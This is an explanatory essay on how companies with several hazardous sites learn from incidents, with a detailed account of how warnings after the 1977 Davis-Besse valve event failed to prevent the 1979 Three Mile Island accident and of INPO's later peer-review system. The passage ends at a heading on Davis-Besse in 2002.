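# How high-hazard organisations learn from incidents across multiple sites, and where oversight fails

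## How a company with many hazardous sites is supposed to learn from incidents

Many companies that produce electricity, fuel and chemicals run more than one hazardous site. A utility may own several nuclear stations, or an oil company several refineries. These sites often share designs, suppliers, procedures and senior managers, so a fault at one may well exist at the others. Learning from incidents means finding out why something went wrong and then changing equipment, procedures or habits so that it does not happen again, at that site or any other. Nuclear power, aviation and process industries such as oil refining and chemicals have all built reporting systems and databases for this. Even so, companies have suffered the same kind of failure more than once when someone in the company or elsewhere in the industry already knew about the danger.

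An incident is any unwanted event, whether or not it harmed anyone. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. A precursor is an earlier event or condition that shares important causes with a later accident. Cross-site learning means a lasting change at one site because of what happened at another, so reading a bulletin without acting on it does not count. People in the nuclear industry use the term "operating experience" for lessons from events at their own and other plants.

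### Why such companies cannot wait for accidents

Most businesses learn a good deal by trial and error. A high-hazard organisation, one whose accidents can kill many people or do lasting damage, cannot safely learn this way. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by a European association of safety and reliability specialists, notes that major accidents are also too rare to supply many lessons. They bring money and attention, which create a chance to make large changes, though the attention tends to fade quickly. Smaller incidents are far more common, but it is harder to win support for expensive changes after an event that hurt nobody.

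A company can learn about accidents from smaller incidents because the two tend to have the same causes. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, argue that similar failures precede both, and that the outcome depends on whether a defence or quick recovery happens to stop them. A hazardous plant has several defences, such as an alarm, a relief valve and a containment wall. They are usually pictured, following the psychologist James Reason, as a stack of slices of Swiss cheese, in which a problem passes through the holes in one or two slices before a later slice stops it. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, therefore treats each of these precursors as a test of the defences. If only the last defence held, the company has learned, without any deaths, that the others failed.

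People do not always read it that way. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where both rubber seals, known as O-rings, had failed. On several earlier flights the first seal had failed and the second had held. AIChE (2018), the American professional body for chemical engineers, counts those flights as near misses that nobody thought serious enough to investigate. A conference abstract, *Using near Misses to Improve Risk Management Decisions* (2013), describes how people tend to mistake a near miss for a marginal success, conclude that they had overestimated the risk, and then behave more riskily.

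Nor is a short list of incidents necessarily a good sign. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, a former safety director at a chemical company, starts from a simple formula. If N is the number of incidents in a period and S the severity of each, then

expected loss = E[N] × E[S].

A company can reduce the loss by making each incident less severe, even while the number of incidents rises. (The formula assumes that severity does not depend on the number of incidents, which is doubtful in a plant under strain.) Cooke cites a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson in which better-performing hospital nursing units reported more errors than worse ones. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count has a reason to want fewer reports, and a drop in reports may only mean that people have stopped reporting incidents.

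### The seven steps

For a lesson to get from one site to another, seven things have to happen in order:

1. Somebody reports the event.
2. Somebody with authority recognises it as a hazard that needs action.
3. An investigation finds the causes.
4. The site fixes them.
5. The company sends the lesson to another site.
6. That site applies it.
7. Later, somebody checks that the change is still there and works.

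Researchers divide the learning process in different ways. Drupsteen and colleagues list eleven steps. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), which draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, lists seven somewhat different ones. Cooke draws the process as a loop, with a branch for sharing lessons with other locations, and points out that one missing link is enough to stop the learning.

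Staff fail to report problems for ordinary reasons, which according to ESReDA include fear of blame, bonuses for accident-free periods, having to write reports after hours, and a suspicion that reports disappear without a response. American nuclear plants had made much progress on this by the early 2000s. Each has a corrective action programme, a formal system for recording problems, finding their causes, assigning fixes and closing them. Carroll says that a typical plant logged more than 2,000 problems a year, 90% of which staff would have ignored a decade before.

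The difficulty then becomes recognising which reports matter. A reported fact can sit in a list of 2,000 until somebody with authority sees that it matters, and Carroll argues that this requires a shared idea of what is normal. According to Carroll, most organisations either fail to heed precursors or respond to them only locally. Cooke adds that a company can receive more reports than it can investigate. It then needs a threshold for investigation, and some reports that matter will fall below it.

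Investigations often stop at the broken part or the operator who skipped a step. ESReDA attributes this partly to lack of time and training, and partly to managers who prefer a technical fix to an organisational change that would reflect on them. In the nuclear plants Carroll studied, the investigating teams wanted to look further for causes, while the managers above them wanted recommendations they could act on and close. Managers sometimes weakened the recommendations or rejected them because of cost.

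The company then has to carry out the fix. ESReDA cites a study of Swedish railways in which almost one in five of the accident board's recommendations led to no corrective action. Drupsteen and colleagues looked closely at three Dutch companies and found that planned actions got lost among those from audits and other investigations. The companies mostly did what they had time and money for, which favoured quick repairs.

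Sending a bulletin to other sites is easy, but transferring the knowledge is harder because much of what an investigator learns is bound up with local equipment and practice, and some of it is never written down. Carroll compares a database entry to an advertisement. An engineer learns from it that a lesson exists and whom to contact, and then has to telephone, visit, or invite somebody over. People can find simple information through casual acquaintances at other plants, but they need closer ties for complicated lessons.

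Staff who receive a lesson from another site have to recognise that it applies to their own plant. According to ESReDA, they usually reply, "that couldn't happen to us; we operate differently". The explosion at Shell Chemical's plant in Deer Park, Texas, in June 1997 shows what can happen when a lesson does not reach staff. A drive shaft blew out of a check valve (a valve that lets fluid through in one direction only) and released a large quantity of flammable gas, which exploded. Several workers had minor injuries. According to Cooke, the federal investigation found that this kind of valve had already failed several times in a similar way, at Deer Park and at other Shell sites, and that the company had not adequately identified, shared or implemented the lessons.

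Evaluating the fixes is the last step in learning from an incident, and it gets the least care. In a survey by Drupsteen and colleagues, 98% of safety professionals said their organisation had formal arrangements for reporting incidents, but only 53% said it had them for evaluating fixes. Evaluations that did take place were often limited to checking whether staff had carried out the action.

### An invented example

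Suppose a company has ten sites and a near miss occurs at one of them. Suppose also that each of the seven steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that a site counts as protected only if all seven succeed. These figures come from no real company. The chance that one particular other site ends up protected is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

A company in which every step works nine times out of ten therefore fails to protect the other site slightly more often than it succeeds. To protect all nine other sites, the first four steps have to succeed once, at the site of the near miss, and the last three have to succeed nine times over:

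0.9⁴ × (0.9³)⁹ = 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.038.

The chance that all nine sites end up protected is under 4%. On average 4.3 of them are protected, and in about 34% of cases the lesson never leaves the site where the incident happened. Perfecting one step does not help much. Flawless investigations would raise the chance for a single site from 48% to 53%, but the chance for all nine would stay close to 4%. Flawless application at the receiving sites would raise the chance for all nine to about 10%. If every step worked 99% of the time, the chance would be 93% for a single site and 73% for all nine.

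These figures depend quite a bit on the assumption that sites succeed or fail independently. If one badly written bulletin or one budget freeze affects all the receiving sites, the last three steps may succeed or fail at all of them together. In the extreme case, the chance of protecting all nine rises to 48%, and the chance of protecting none rises from 34% to 52%. Independence also matters for repeated events. Three near misses of the same kind, each with an independent 48% chance of getting the lesson to a particular site, would give that site about an 86% chance of getting it at least once. If the same manager dismisses all three for the same reason, the second and third do not improve the site's chance.

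Drupsteen and colleagues made a comparable calculation with survey answers from 303 safety professionals in seven Dutch sectors. They asked how well each step worked in practice and grouped the answers into four stages. 65% thought their organisation did well at investigation, 60% at planning the response, 51% at carrying it out and 38% at evaluating it. Multiplying these percentages gives just under 8%, which they describe as the share of "learning potential" that organisations use. The 8% figure is not a success rate for lessons, because the percentages count opinions, many of them from people who run the investigations themselves. An organisation that is good at one stage is also probably good at the next, so the share that does well at all four could be as high as 38%. The steady decline from the first stage to the last is more useful than the combined figure.

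### Who watches the chain

Line managers decide whether a report matters and pay for the fix, but they are also responsible for production, which the fix may interrupt. The site's safety staff typically run the corrective action programme and lead investigations. ESReDA suggests checking where safety staff sit in the organisation chart and whether top management has ever acted on a concern they raised.

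Corporate oversight of the sites consists of audits from headquarters, review by executives, and the board. Headquarters can see when the same fault turns up in two places, which a single site can't easily do. Cooke recommends audits to confirm that fixes have been made. Drupsteen and colleagues are more guarded, because an audit that concentrates on documents shows what the company says it does and may miss what people do on shift. The board is even further from the sites and depends on summaries that others prepare.

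Outside oversight comes from bodies the company does not control. A regulator can fine a company or shut a plant, and sees the sites of many companies. Accident investigators arrive after an accident. Peer reviewers are experienced people from other companies in the industry who know the work but have no legal power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to spread lessons.

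A regulator's inspection does not guarantee that a plant is safe. In 1984 gas from Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, and the following year a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had a similar, much smaller release, after which hospitals treated about 100 people. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, recounts that the federal workplace safety agency had inspected the West Virginia plant shortly beforehand and declared it very safe. After the release, the agency inspected it again, found an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company. Perrow takes this as an example of hindsight in investigations. Hindsight may explain why the second verdict was so harsh, but the agency's earlier confidence in the plant needs another explanation.

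### Four stages of learning

A company can complete all seven steps and still learn very little if the lesson it passes on is shallow. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two depths of learning. Single-loop learning fixes a deviation within existing assumptions, such as by replacing a leaking valve. Double-loop learning questions those assumptions, for instance by asking why the plant keeps buying that valve or why the staff put up with leaks.

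Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka (2002), in *Learning From Organizational Experience*, combine this distinction with another, between learning that people improvise and learning that follows a set structure. Out of about ten years of research in nuclear and chemical plants they get four stages:

| | Improvised | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Single-loop | Local | Control |
| Double-loop | Open | Deep learning |

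In the local stage, knowledge stays with the work group that has it. Early nuclear plants were like this, and their craft workers believed in running equipment until it broke. In the control stage, managers add procedures, training and supervision, and investigators look for the rule somebody broke. The open stage begins when people at all levels can admit doubt and raise problems without fear. The deep learning stage adds disciplined methods for finding causes in the organisation itself. Carroll and colleagues found little deep learning in either industry.

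Their example of a control-stage investigation concerns a fall at a nuclear plant. A supervisor sent three men to replace light bulbs in a machine shop without putting anyone in charge or briefing them on the risks. One of them, whom the researchers call Joe, climbed onto the roof of a shed inside the building. His hand went through a skylight, which was itself a near miss, but he carried on. Then a roof panel gave way, and he fell ten feet, breaking a shoulder blade, a rib and three small bones near the spine.

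A team from several departments investigated and noticed a local taste for risk. The most senior of the three men had told the others they would love the job because it was "kind of tight up there". But the report concluded that Joe, the employee in charge and the supervisor had failed to follow the accident prevention manual. It recommended a full-time safety person, clearer expectations from managers, more detailed guidance on working at height, counselling for those involved, and perhaps a company-wide programme on the subject. One team member recalled that somebody in upper management objected to each of their three drafts until the plant manager stepped in.

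This was progress for a plant where each group had worked in its own way, and Carroll and colleagues present it as a move from the local stage to the control stage. But it was still single-loop learning. A deeper inquiry might have examined why the job required anyone to cross a roof, or why three men saw warning signs and none stopped. The company-wide programme would have taken the rule to the other sites. Those sites presumably had the rule already, but they lacked an explanation of why people ignored it.

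Carroll and colleagues contrast this with a fire at a petrochemical plant that cost $16 million. Operators had fired the burners of a heater unevenly, which raised output without setting off alarms. Maintenance staff had adopted a new way of cleaning the tubes without checking whether it removed the coke inside. Together these changes moved the hottest point above the temperature sensor, and a tube burst there. The investigators concluded that departments were changing things without asking about side effects, rather than blaming the operators. The plant then brought in a formal review of proposed changes. Six months later, one team member thought people took the review seriously, but another called it "just a lot of talk".

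Carroll and colleagues say the stages are a way of sorting cases, and they did not measure whether plants in the later stages have fewer accidents. But their explanation of why companies get stuck at the control stage is plausible. To reach the open stage, managers have to question their assumptions and loosen their structures at the same time, and both go against an engineer's training.

### What four theories predict

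Perrow's 1984 theory of normal accidents applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled one, a failure quickly sets off another. When a system is both, two or three small failures will sooner or later combine and defeat the safeguards. The theory predicts a limit to learning, because the next accident will be a combination nobody has seen. It also predicts that investigations will tend to blame operators and leave the system unchanged. Scott Sagan, who applied the theory to American nuclear weapons, added that rival groups inside an organisation will block or distort lessons that threaten them. But Perrow regards accidents caused by such combinations of failures as rare. Most accidents, including Bhopal and Challenger, come from avoidable mistakes, and the limit doesn't apply to them.

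High-reliability theory is more optimistic. It grew out of studies of organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe their habits as a preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to daily operations, commitment to recovery, and deference to whoever knows most. The theory predicts that an organisation can prevent large failures by looking for small ones and acting on them. Cooke tries to reconcile it with Perrow's view by arguing that incidents are inevitable but a company that learns from them becomes more reliable over time. In Cooke's simulation of the Westray coal mine in Canada, where an explosion killed 26 miners in 1992, adding a learning system sharply reduces losses. This is weak evidence because the simulation is built on the assumption that corrective actions make incidents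 less severe.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015; first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way a departure from a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. Vaughan had expected to find managers at the space agency NASA breaking rules, but the archives showed people following them, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers examined the seals after flights and made repairs, the shuttle kept coming back, and the agency came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. This fits poorly with AIChE's statement that the seal failures did not seem worth investigating. The investigations seem instead to have helped make the damage look normal. If Vaughan is right, people recognise a warning sign less readily each time it recurs without harm, even where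 reporting, analysis and repair continue. Foam had also struck the shuttle on earlier flights before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, is that an organisation's structure can hide information without anyone intending it. Specialists work in separate units, each with its own vocabulary, and every level passes a shorter account to the level above, so doubts are lost. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes it as a lack of communication within the layers of the agency's administration, which made the normalisation of deviance worse. The idea predicts that lessons will stop at the boundaries between units, and a company with ten sites has many of those. It also gives a reason to doubt that several layers of oversight protect a company as well as they seem to, because the auditors, the board and the regulator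 are likely to miss the same thing if they all work from the same summary.

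## The 1977 Davis-Besse warning and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because a gauge reading led them to think the reactor had plenty of water. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators made the same mistake. Nothing serious followed at Davis-Besse, but at Three Mile Island part of the reactor core melted. The plants had different owners, but the same vendor, Babcock & Wilcox, supplied both reactors. A lesson from one plant could therefore reach the other through the vendor, which advised all its customers, or through the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Several people in these two organisations recognised the danger in time and described it in writing.

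### Why a rising gauge meant a leaking reactor

The water that cools such a reactor is far above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because it is under great pressure. A tall tank called the pressurizer, connected at its base to the cooling pipes, maintains that pressure. It holds water with a cushion of steam on top. These plants had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer. This normally works because the pressurizer level falls when the system loses water.

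The inference fails if the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, which is where the relief valve sits. Steam escapes and the pressure drops. Water elsewhere in the system then begins to boil, and the steam takes up far more room than the water did, so it pushes water up into the pressurizer towards the open valve. The level rises while the plant is losing water. (Something similar happens with a shaken bottle of lemonade, where foam fills the neck while the bottle is emptying.)

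Operators had also learned to fear a high water level. If the system fills completely with water, which they called "going solid", it has no cushion of steam, and a small rise in temperature can raise the pressure enough to damage pipes. When the level climbed, both crews concluded there was too much water and cut back the emergency high-pressure injection pumps, which were replacing the water that had leaked.

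The operators at Three Mile Island had a second misleading instrument. The control-room light for the relief valve showed only that a signal had been sent to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. They cut the emergency pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, 1979) found that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone.

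Other readings pointed to a leak, but the crew had an explanation for most of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that about 32 minutes into the accident, the water leaving the core was hotter than the instruments could measure, and the operators thought the instruments had failed. Six minutes later they switched off the pumps that had been draining the reactor building for nearly half an hour, without asking where the water was coming from. More than 100 alarms had sounded early on, and the printer that logged them ran over an hour behind.

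| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power beforehand | 9% | 97% |
| Operators' response to the rising level | Cut back emergency cooling | Cut back emergency cooling |
| Time until they shut off the leak | About 20 minutes | Over two hours |
| Damage | None of consequence | About half the core melted |

Low power and a correct diagnosis saved Davis-Besse. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, roughly in proportion to the power at which it has been running. The two reactors were of similar size, but Davis-Besse had been running at low power, so it had at most about a tenth as much heat to remove, and probably much less because its fuel was nearly new. According to Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, the crews at both plants responded in virtually the same way for the first 20 minutes, until Mike Derivan, an operator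 at Davis-Besse, understood the problem. The Davis-Besse crew then closed a second valve, the block valve, which stopped the leak. The low power had given them time that a crew at full power might not have, so a reader of the event report could take too much comfort from their recovery.

The containment building, the last defence at Three Mile Island, mostly held. The Kemeny Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 10.6 million curies stayed in the building's water. It estimated the accident's cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the reactor could be repaired, but the owner never repaired it.

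### The warning inside Babcock & Wilcox

Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to look into the Davis-Besse event. On 1 November 1977 Kelly wrote to seven colleagues that operators there had interfered with the emergency pumps twice, in September and October. He wondered whether the company was giving its customers enough guidance, and proposed a rule that operators could follow without knowing that a valve was open. Once the pumps had started, operators should leave them on unless the pressure and the pressurizer level were both rising and the temperature was steady or falling.

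Frank Walters, in the department that advised operating plants, replied nine days later that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, considering their training. The training assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak. Walters described the training accurately, but at Davis-Besse the pressure had fallen while the level rose, so the event had already shown the assumption to be wrong. By defending the operators, Walters was defending the assumption too, which is a very clear case of single-loop learning. He also worried that Kelly's rule would make a plant go solid.

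Bert Dunn, who was senior to Kelly and managed the analysis of emergency core cooling, then backed Kelly's concern. On 9 February 1978 he wrote to Jim Taylor, the company's manager of licensing, in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He called the matter a serious concern and wrote that full injection flow had to continue until the pumps alone could make up for the reactor's heat. He added that if Davis-Besse had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

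Taylor's department dealt with the regulator, but any instruction to the plants had to come from Walters's department. Dunn revised the rule a week later after discussing it with people there, and he seems to have thought this settled the matter. On 3 August 1978, however, Walters's manager, Donald Hallman, wrote to Bruce Karrasch, who headed the group responsible for making the parts of the plant work together. Hallman explained that no instruction had gone out because two questions were still open: whether filling the system would cause a damaging jump in pressure before the relief valves opened, and whether the water rushing through the valves would damage the pipes and tank beyond. He also mentioned that the core might be uncovered if plants kept to the present policy. Karrasch later testified that he had thought the questions were routine and had passed them to staff. Hallman had no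 written answer by the time of the accident.

None of these people rejected the warning. Hallman's questions were reasonable, and a careless instruction could have caused a different accident. But while they went unanswered, the plants continued a practice that the company's own specialist believed could uncover a core. The department had in effect asked for proof that the new rule was safe, but not that the old one was. A damaged core would also be much worse than a burst tank. An interim instruction to keep the pumps running whenever pressure was low would have been imperfect, but it would have covered the case that mattered most.

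The company had other reasons to take stuck valves seriously. Valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before Three Mile Island, and it had neither told its customers about these failures nor stressed them in its training. Its reactors had run for a total of only about thirty reactor-years, so a valve had stuck open roughly once for every three or four years that a plant operated. Operators were therefore likely to need instructions on what to do when it happened.

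A federal rule already required vendors to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (1980) concerns a late-1979 investigation into whether the company had broken that rule. The owner of Three Mile Island also sued the company in a federal court in New York. Evidence from the case includes the *Deposition of James David Phinney* (1982). The parties settled before judgment, so the court never decided whether the missing instruction had caused the accident.

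### What reached the regulator

The NRC investigated the Davis-Besse event but did not tell other utilities what the operators should have done. According to the Kemeny Commission, the agency focused mostly on large pipe breaks and gave too little attention to small leaks like this one. A large break empties the system quickly and automatic equipment handles most of the response, whereas a small leak leaves operators time to intervene wrongly.

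In January 1978 an NRC reviewer, Sanford Israel, drafted a note pointing out that the pressurizer level might mislead operators into stopping the emergency pumps too soon. His branch chief, Thomas Novak, circulated it to the branch's staff, who reviewed applications for new plants and took the note as guidance on what to ask applicants. It did not go to the utilities already operating reactors.

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large government-owned utility, had also found the problem by analysing very small leaks in the Babcock & Wilcox reactor design, which the Authority was using for a new plant. He found that the pressurizer level could rise while the pressure fell, so the level was a poor guide to when operators could safely stop the pumps. The Authority sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. The company treated it as a customer's technical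 query about a plant still under construction, and answered only in early 1979. Copies also reached the NRC and its independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, but Israel's copy came informally from a committee member, and nobody at the NRC was responsible for turning the analysis into advice for operating plants.

James Creswell, an NRC inspector responsible for Davis-Besse, pursued several concerns about incidents there, including the operators' handling of the pumps. His superiors thought the agency had already reviewed the incidents. Early in 1979 Creswell took the unusual step of asking for the information to go to the boards that hold hearings on reactor licences. Dudley Thompson, an official in the agency's inspection office, sent such material to the licensing staff on 1 and 12 March and again later that month (Thompson, 1979, *Information for Board Notification*).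 The boards were those for Davis-Besse Units 2 and 3 and for Midland in Michigan, none of which was operating, so even a prompt notification would have gone to people deciding about future reactors. Creswell also took his concerns in person to two of the NRC's five commissioners, six days before the accident.

The agency therefore had two routes for the warning, licensing reviews and licensing boards, and both concerned plants that did not yet exist. This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, because the agency had divided its work so that no part of it handled lessons about how operators behave at plants already running.

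The utility had missed warnings of its own. After an incident in April 1978, a control-room operator at Three Mile Island complained to superiors about the control room's design, and the utility did nothing. Carroll also mentions recurrent problems there with the same equipment that failed in 1979. Herman Dieckamp, the utility's president, told the Kemeny Commission that one of the most significant lessons was "the degree to which the inadequacies of that experience feedback loop" had left the plant vulnerable. The remark is fair, though he had an interest in spreading responsibility to the vendor and the regulator. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to provide this feedback, but Davis-Besse later missed another serious problem, the corrosion found there in 2002.

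### Was the accident foreseeable?

This account is open to the objection of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them which side had won. Those people rated the outcome they had heard as more likely beforehand than others did, even when asked to answer as if they had not known it. An investigator working backwards from a melted core will easily find Dunn's memo, but will not be looking for all the other memos that warned of events that never happened.

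Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, observe that lawyers for accident victims invariably find a "smoking gun" of unheeded warnings. If so, we learn rather little from finding one. We would learn more from knowing how many equally alarming warnings were circulating and how many were not followed by an accident. Nobody seems to have counted them for Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. Across the industry, plants were sending the NRC thousands of event reports a year, and none of the nine stuck valves had led to serious damage. Marcus and Nichols also list the accident as an exact replica of events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland. This overstates its similarity to the Ohio event, which started at 9% power and ended after 20 minutes. Those differences made the Ohio event look unimportant.

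The five people's warnings were not all independent. Kelly, Dunn and Creswell all started from the events at Davis-Besse, and Israel's note drew partly on questions that Michelson's work had prompted. That leaves perhaps two independent sources, the Davis-Besse event and Michelson's calculation. They are weaker evidence than five separate warnings would have been, but still have some value because both identified the same misleading gauge.

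Judging without hindsight is fairer, and I think there is a fairly strong case that someone could still have picked out Dunn's memo in February 1978.

Dunn was the manager responsible for the subject, and his warning rested on a real event as well as on theory. He warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and might have damaged the fuel. The remedy was a page of instructions. Any sensible screening rule would give weight to those features, and Dunn's readers could see all of them at the time. His central claim was also easy to check, because the Davis-Besse records showed the pressuriser level rising as the pressure fell.

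The company may not have needed to pick out Dunn's memo, because it could have investigated every memo like it. Suppose, for illustration, that it had 100 equally alarming memos over 18 months, and that settling each one took an engineer two weeks. That is 200 weeks of work, or about four engineers for a year. The accident cost at least $1 billion, so this would have been worth paying for even if 99 of the memos had come to nothing. Competition for attention explains why a busy manager puts memos aside, but it is a weaker excuse for a company that could have hired more people to read them.

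The general type of accident was also foreseeable, though not which plant it would happen at or in which year. The Kemeny Commission cited WASH-1400, a 1974 government study that found small leaks much more likely than the large breaks that plants were designed around. The commission argued from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. If "expected" means an average of one in that period, the chance of at least one was about 63%.

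It is harder to show that an instruction would have prevented the accident. The Kemeny Commission concluded that Dunn's warning could have done so if the company had heeded it. But a letter would have had to overcome years of training against letting the pressuriser fill completely with water, in a control room full of alarms. Kelly's rule had a good chance of working because it did not depend on a correct diagnosis. Under that rule, the crew at Three Mile Island would have had to keep the pumps on because the pressure was low. Crews would still have needed to practise the rule on a simulator as well as have it in writing.

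The case also bears on Perrow's theory of normal accidents, for which Three Mile Island was the original example. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, regarded the new training and improved equipment that followed as useful but minor. In a later book, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), Perrow wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that management failures, especially in passing on information, explain the accident better. Both accounts take the blame off the operators. The memos favour Hopkins on whether anyone could have learned enough to prevent the accident. The central combination of a stuck valve, a rising level and throttled pumps was not unforeseen, because it had already happened at Davis-Besse. Perrow is more persuasive about what the crew faced at four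 in the morning, when they had confusing readings and did not have the memos.

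## The US nuclear industry's system for sharing lessons, and what it missed in 2002

The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They wanted it to identify the important events at each plant, tell all the other plants how to respond, and check that they had done so. According to Carroll, they also hoped to prevent further regulation. The industry's record improved greatly over the next twenty years. But in March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid down to a thin steel lining. INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been warning plants about this acid since the early 1980s.

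### How INPO gets companies to share lessons

Plants report their events to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose staff screen them for anything that could matter elsewhere. INPO issues notices in several grades. Lower-grade notices describe an event, and each plant decides how to respond. The highest-grade notice, which INPO for many years called a Significant Operating Experience Report, contains numbered recommendations that every plant has to answer. Utilities also lend staff to INPO, which gives them personal contacts at other plants.

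INPO checks the answers through peer evaluation. Roughly every two years, a team spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and reading documents. Several members are on loan from other utilities, so they know the job and can take good ideas back to their own plants. The team checks whether the plant has carried out earlier recommendations, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO therefore concentrates on the last three of the seven steps, in which a lesson reaches another site, changes something there and stays in place.

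INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO relied on embarrassment instead. Once a year, its president showed the assembled chief executives every company's ratings, by name. The utilities also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

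Embarrassment did not always work. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO wrote to the owner's leaders, blaming corporate management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends partly on the regulator's backing. Executives can more easily ignore a bad rating if nobody has the power to close their plant.

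### Why competitors would cooperate

Rees's main explanation for this cooperation is that the public and politicians do not distinguish much between careful and careless operators, so a serious accident at one plant would hurt all the others. After the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling looked to other dangerous industries for models. It made a similar point, noting that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. Most utilities in the 1980s were also regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping each other.

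Shared fate does not by itself make a company careful, because the company bears only part of the cost of its own accident. Suppose that a repair costs $3 million and lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that the accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion and the rest of the industry $20 billion. (These figures are invented.) The expected saving is

0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million for the owner,

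0.001 × $22 billion = $22 million for the whole industry.

The owner would rather not make the repair, but everyone else wants it made. The other companies also have a reason to leave the policing to somebody else. INPO deals with both problems by spreading the cost of inspection over all its members and by making sure a careless owner faces higher premiums and a worse reputation before an accident happens.

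A separate organisation lobbies for the nuclear industry, which probably makes INPO's standards more credible. By contrast, the American Petroleum Institute both writes drilling standards and lobbies for oil companies, and the oil spill commission found that it had let its safety standards fall towards a level almost any operator could meet.

INPO keeps its notices and evaluations confidential. Fear of the public's reaction gives companies a reason to share bad news with each other and to keep it from everyone else. Confidentiality presumably makes plant staff franker with INPO's visitors, and it may make a chief executive readier to accept a harsh rating. NRC inspectors can read the evaluations, but neighbours and investors cannot. A campaign group sued for INPO reports held by the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them.

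### How much of the improvement came from INPO

Around 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the plants produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. The NRC's count of significant events fell from roughly two per reactor in the mid-1980s to fewer than one for every ten reactors by 2000.

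World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's chief executive and a former chairman told the oil spill commission in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed safety and performance. It is hard to judge how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every American plant belonged to it from the beginning and there is no comparison group. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after 1979. In a 1996 speech that Carroll quotes, the NRC's chairman credited the gains of the 1990s to work by both the agency and the industry on maintenance, risk analysis and self-assessment. Reactors changed owners, and crews gained experience as early faults were fixed, although ageing brought new faults such as cracking. About ten reactors closed permanently between 1989 and 1998, many of them poor performers, which raised the industry average.

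The timing helps a little in judging INPO's effect. Shutdowns fell mostly in the 1980s, which fits INPO's early work and the NRC's new rules equally well. Output rose mostly in the 1990s, when utilities faced more competition, so INPO is a less likely explanation for that rise.

High output is also not a reliable sign of safety, because a plant that keeps running with a leak produces more electricity than one that shuts down to find it. Until 2002 the NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer.

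### What the workers found at Davis-Besse

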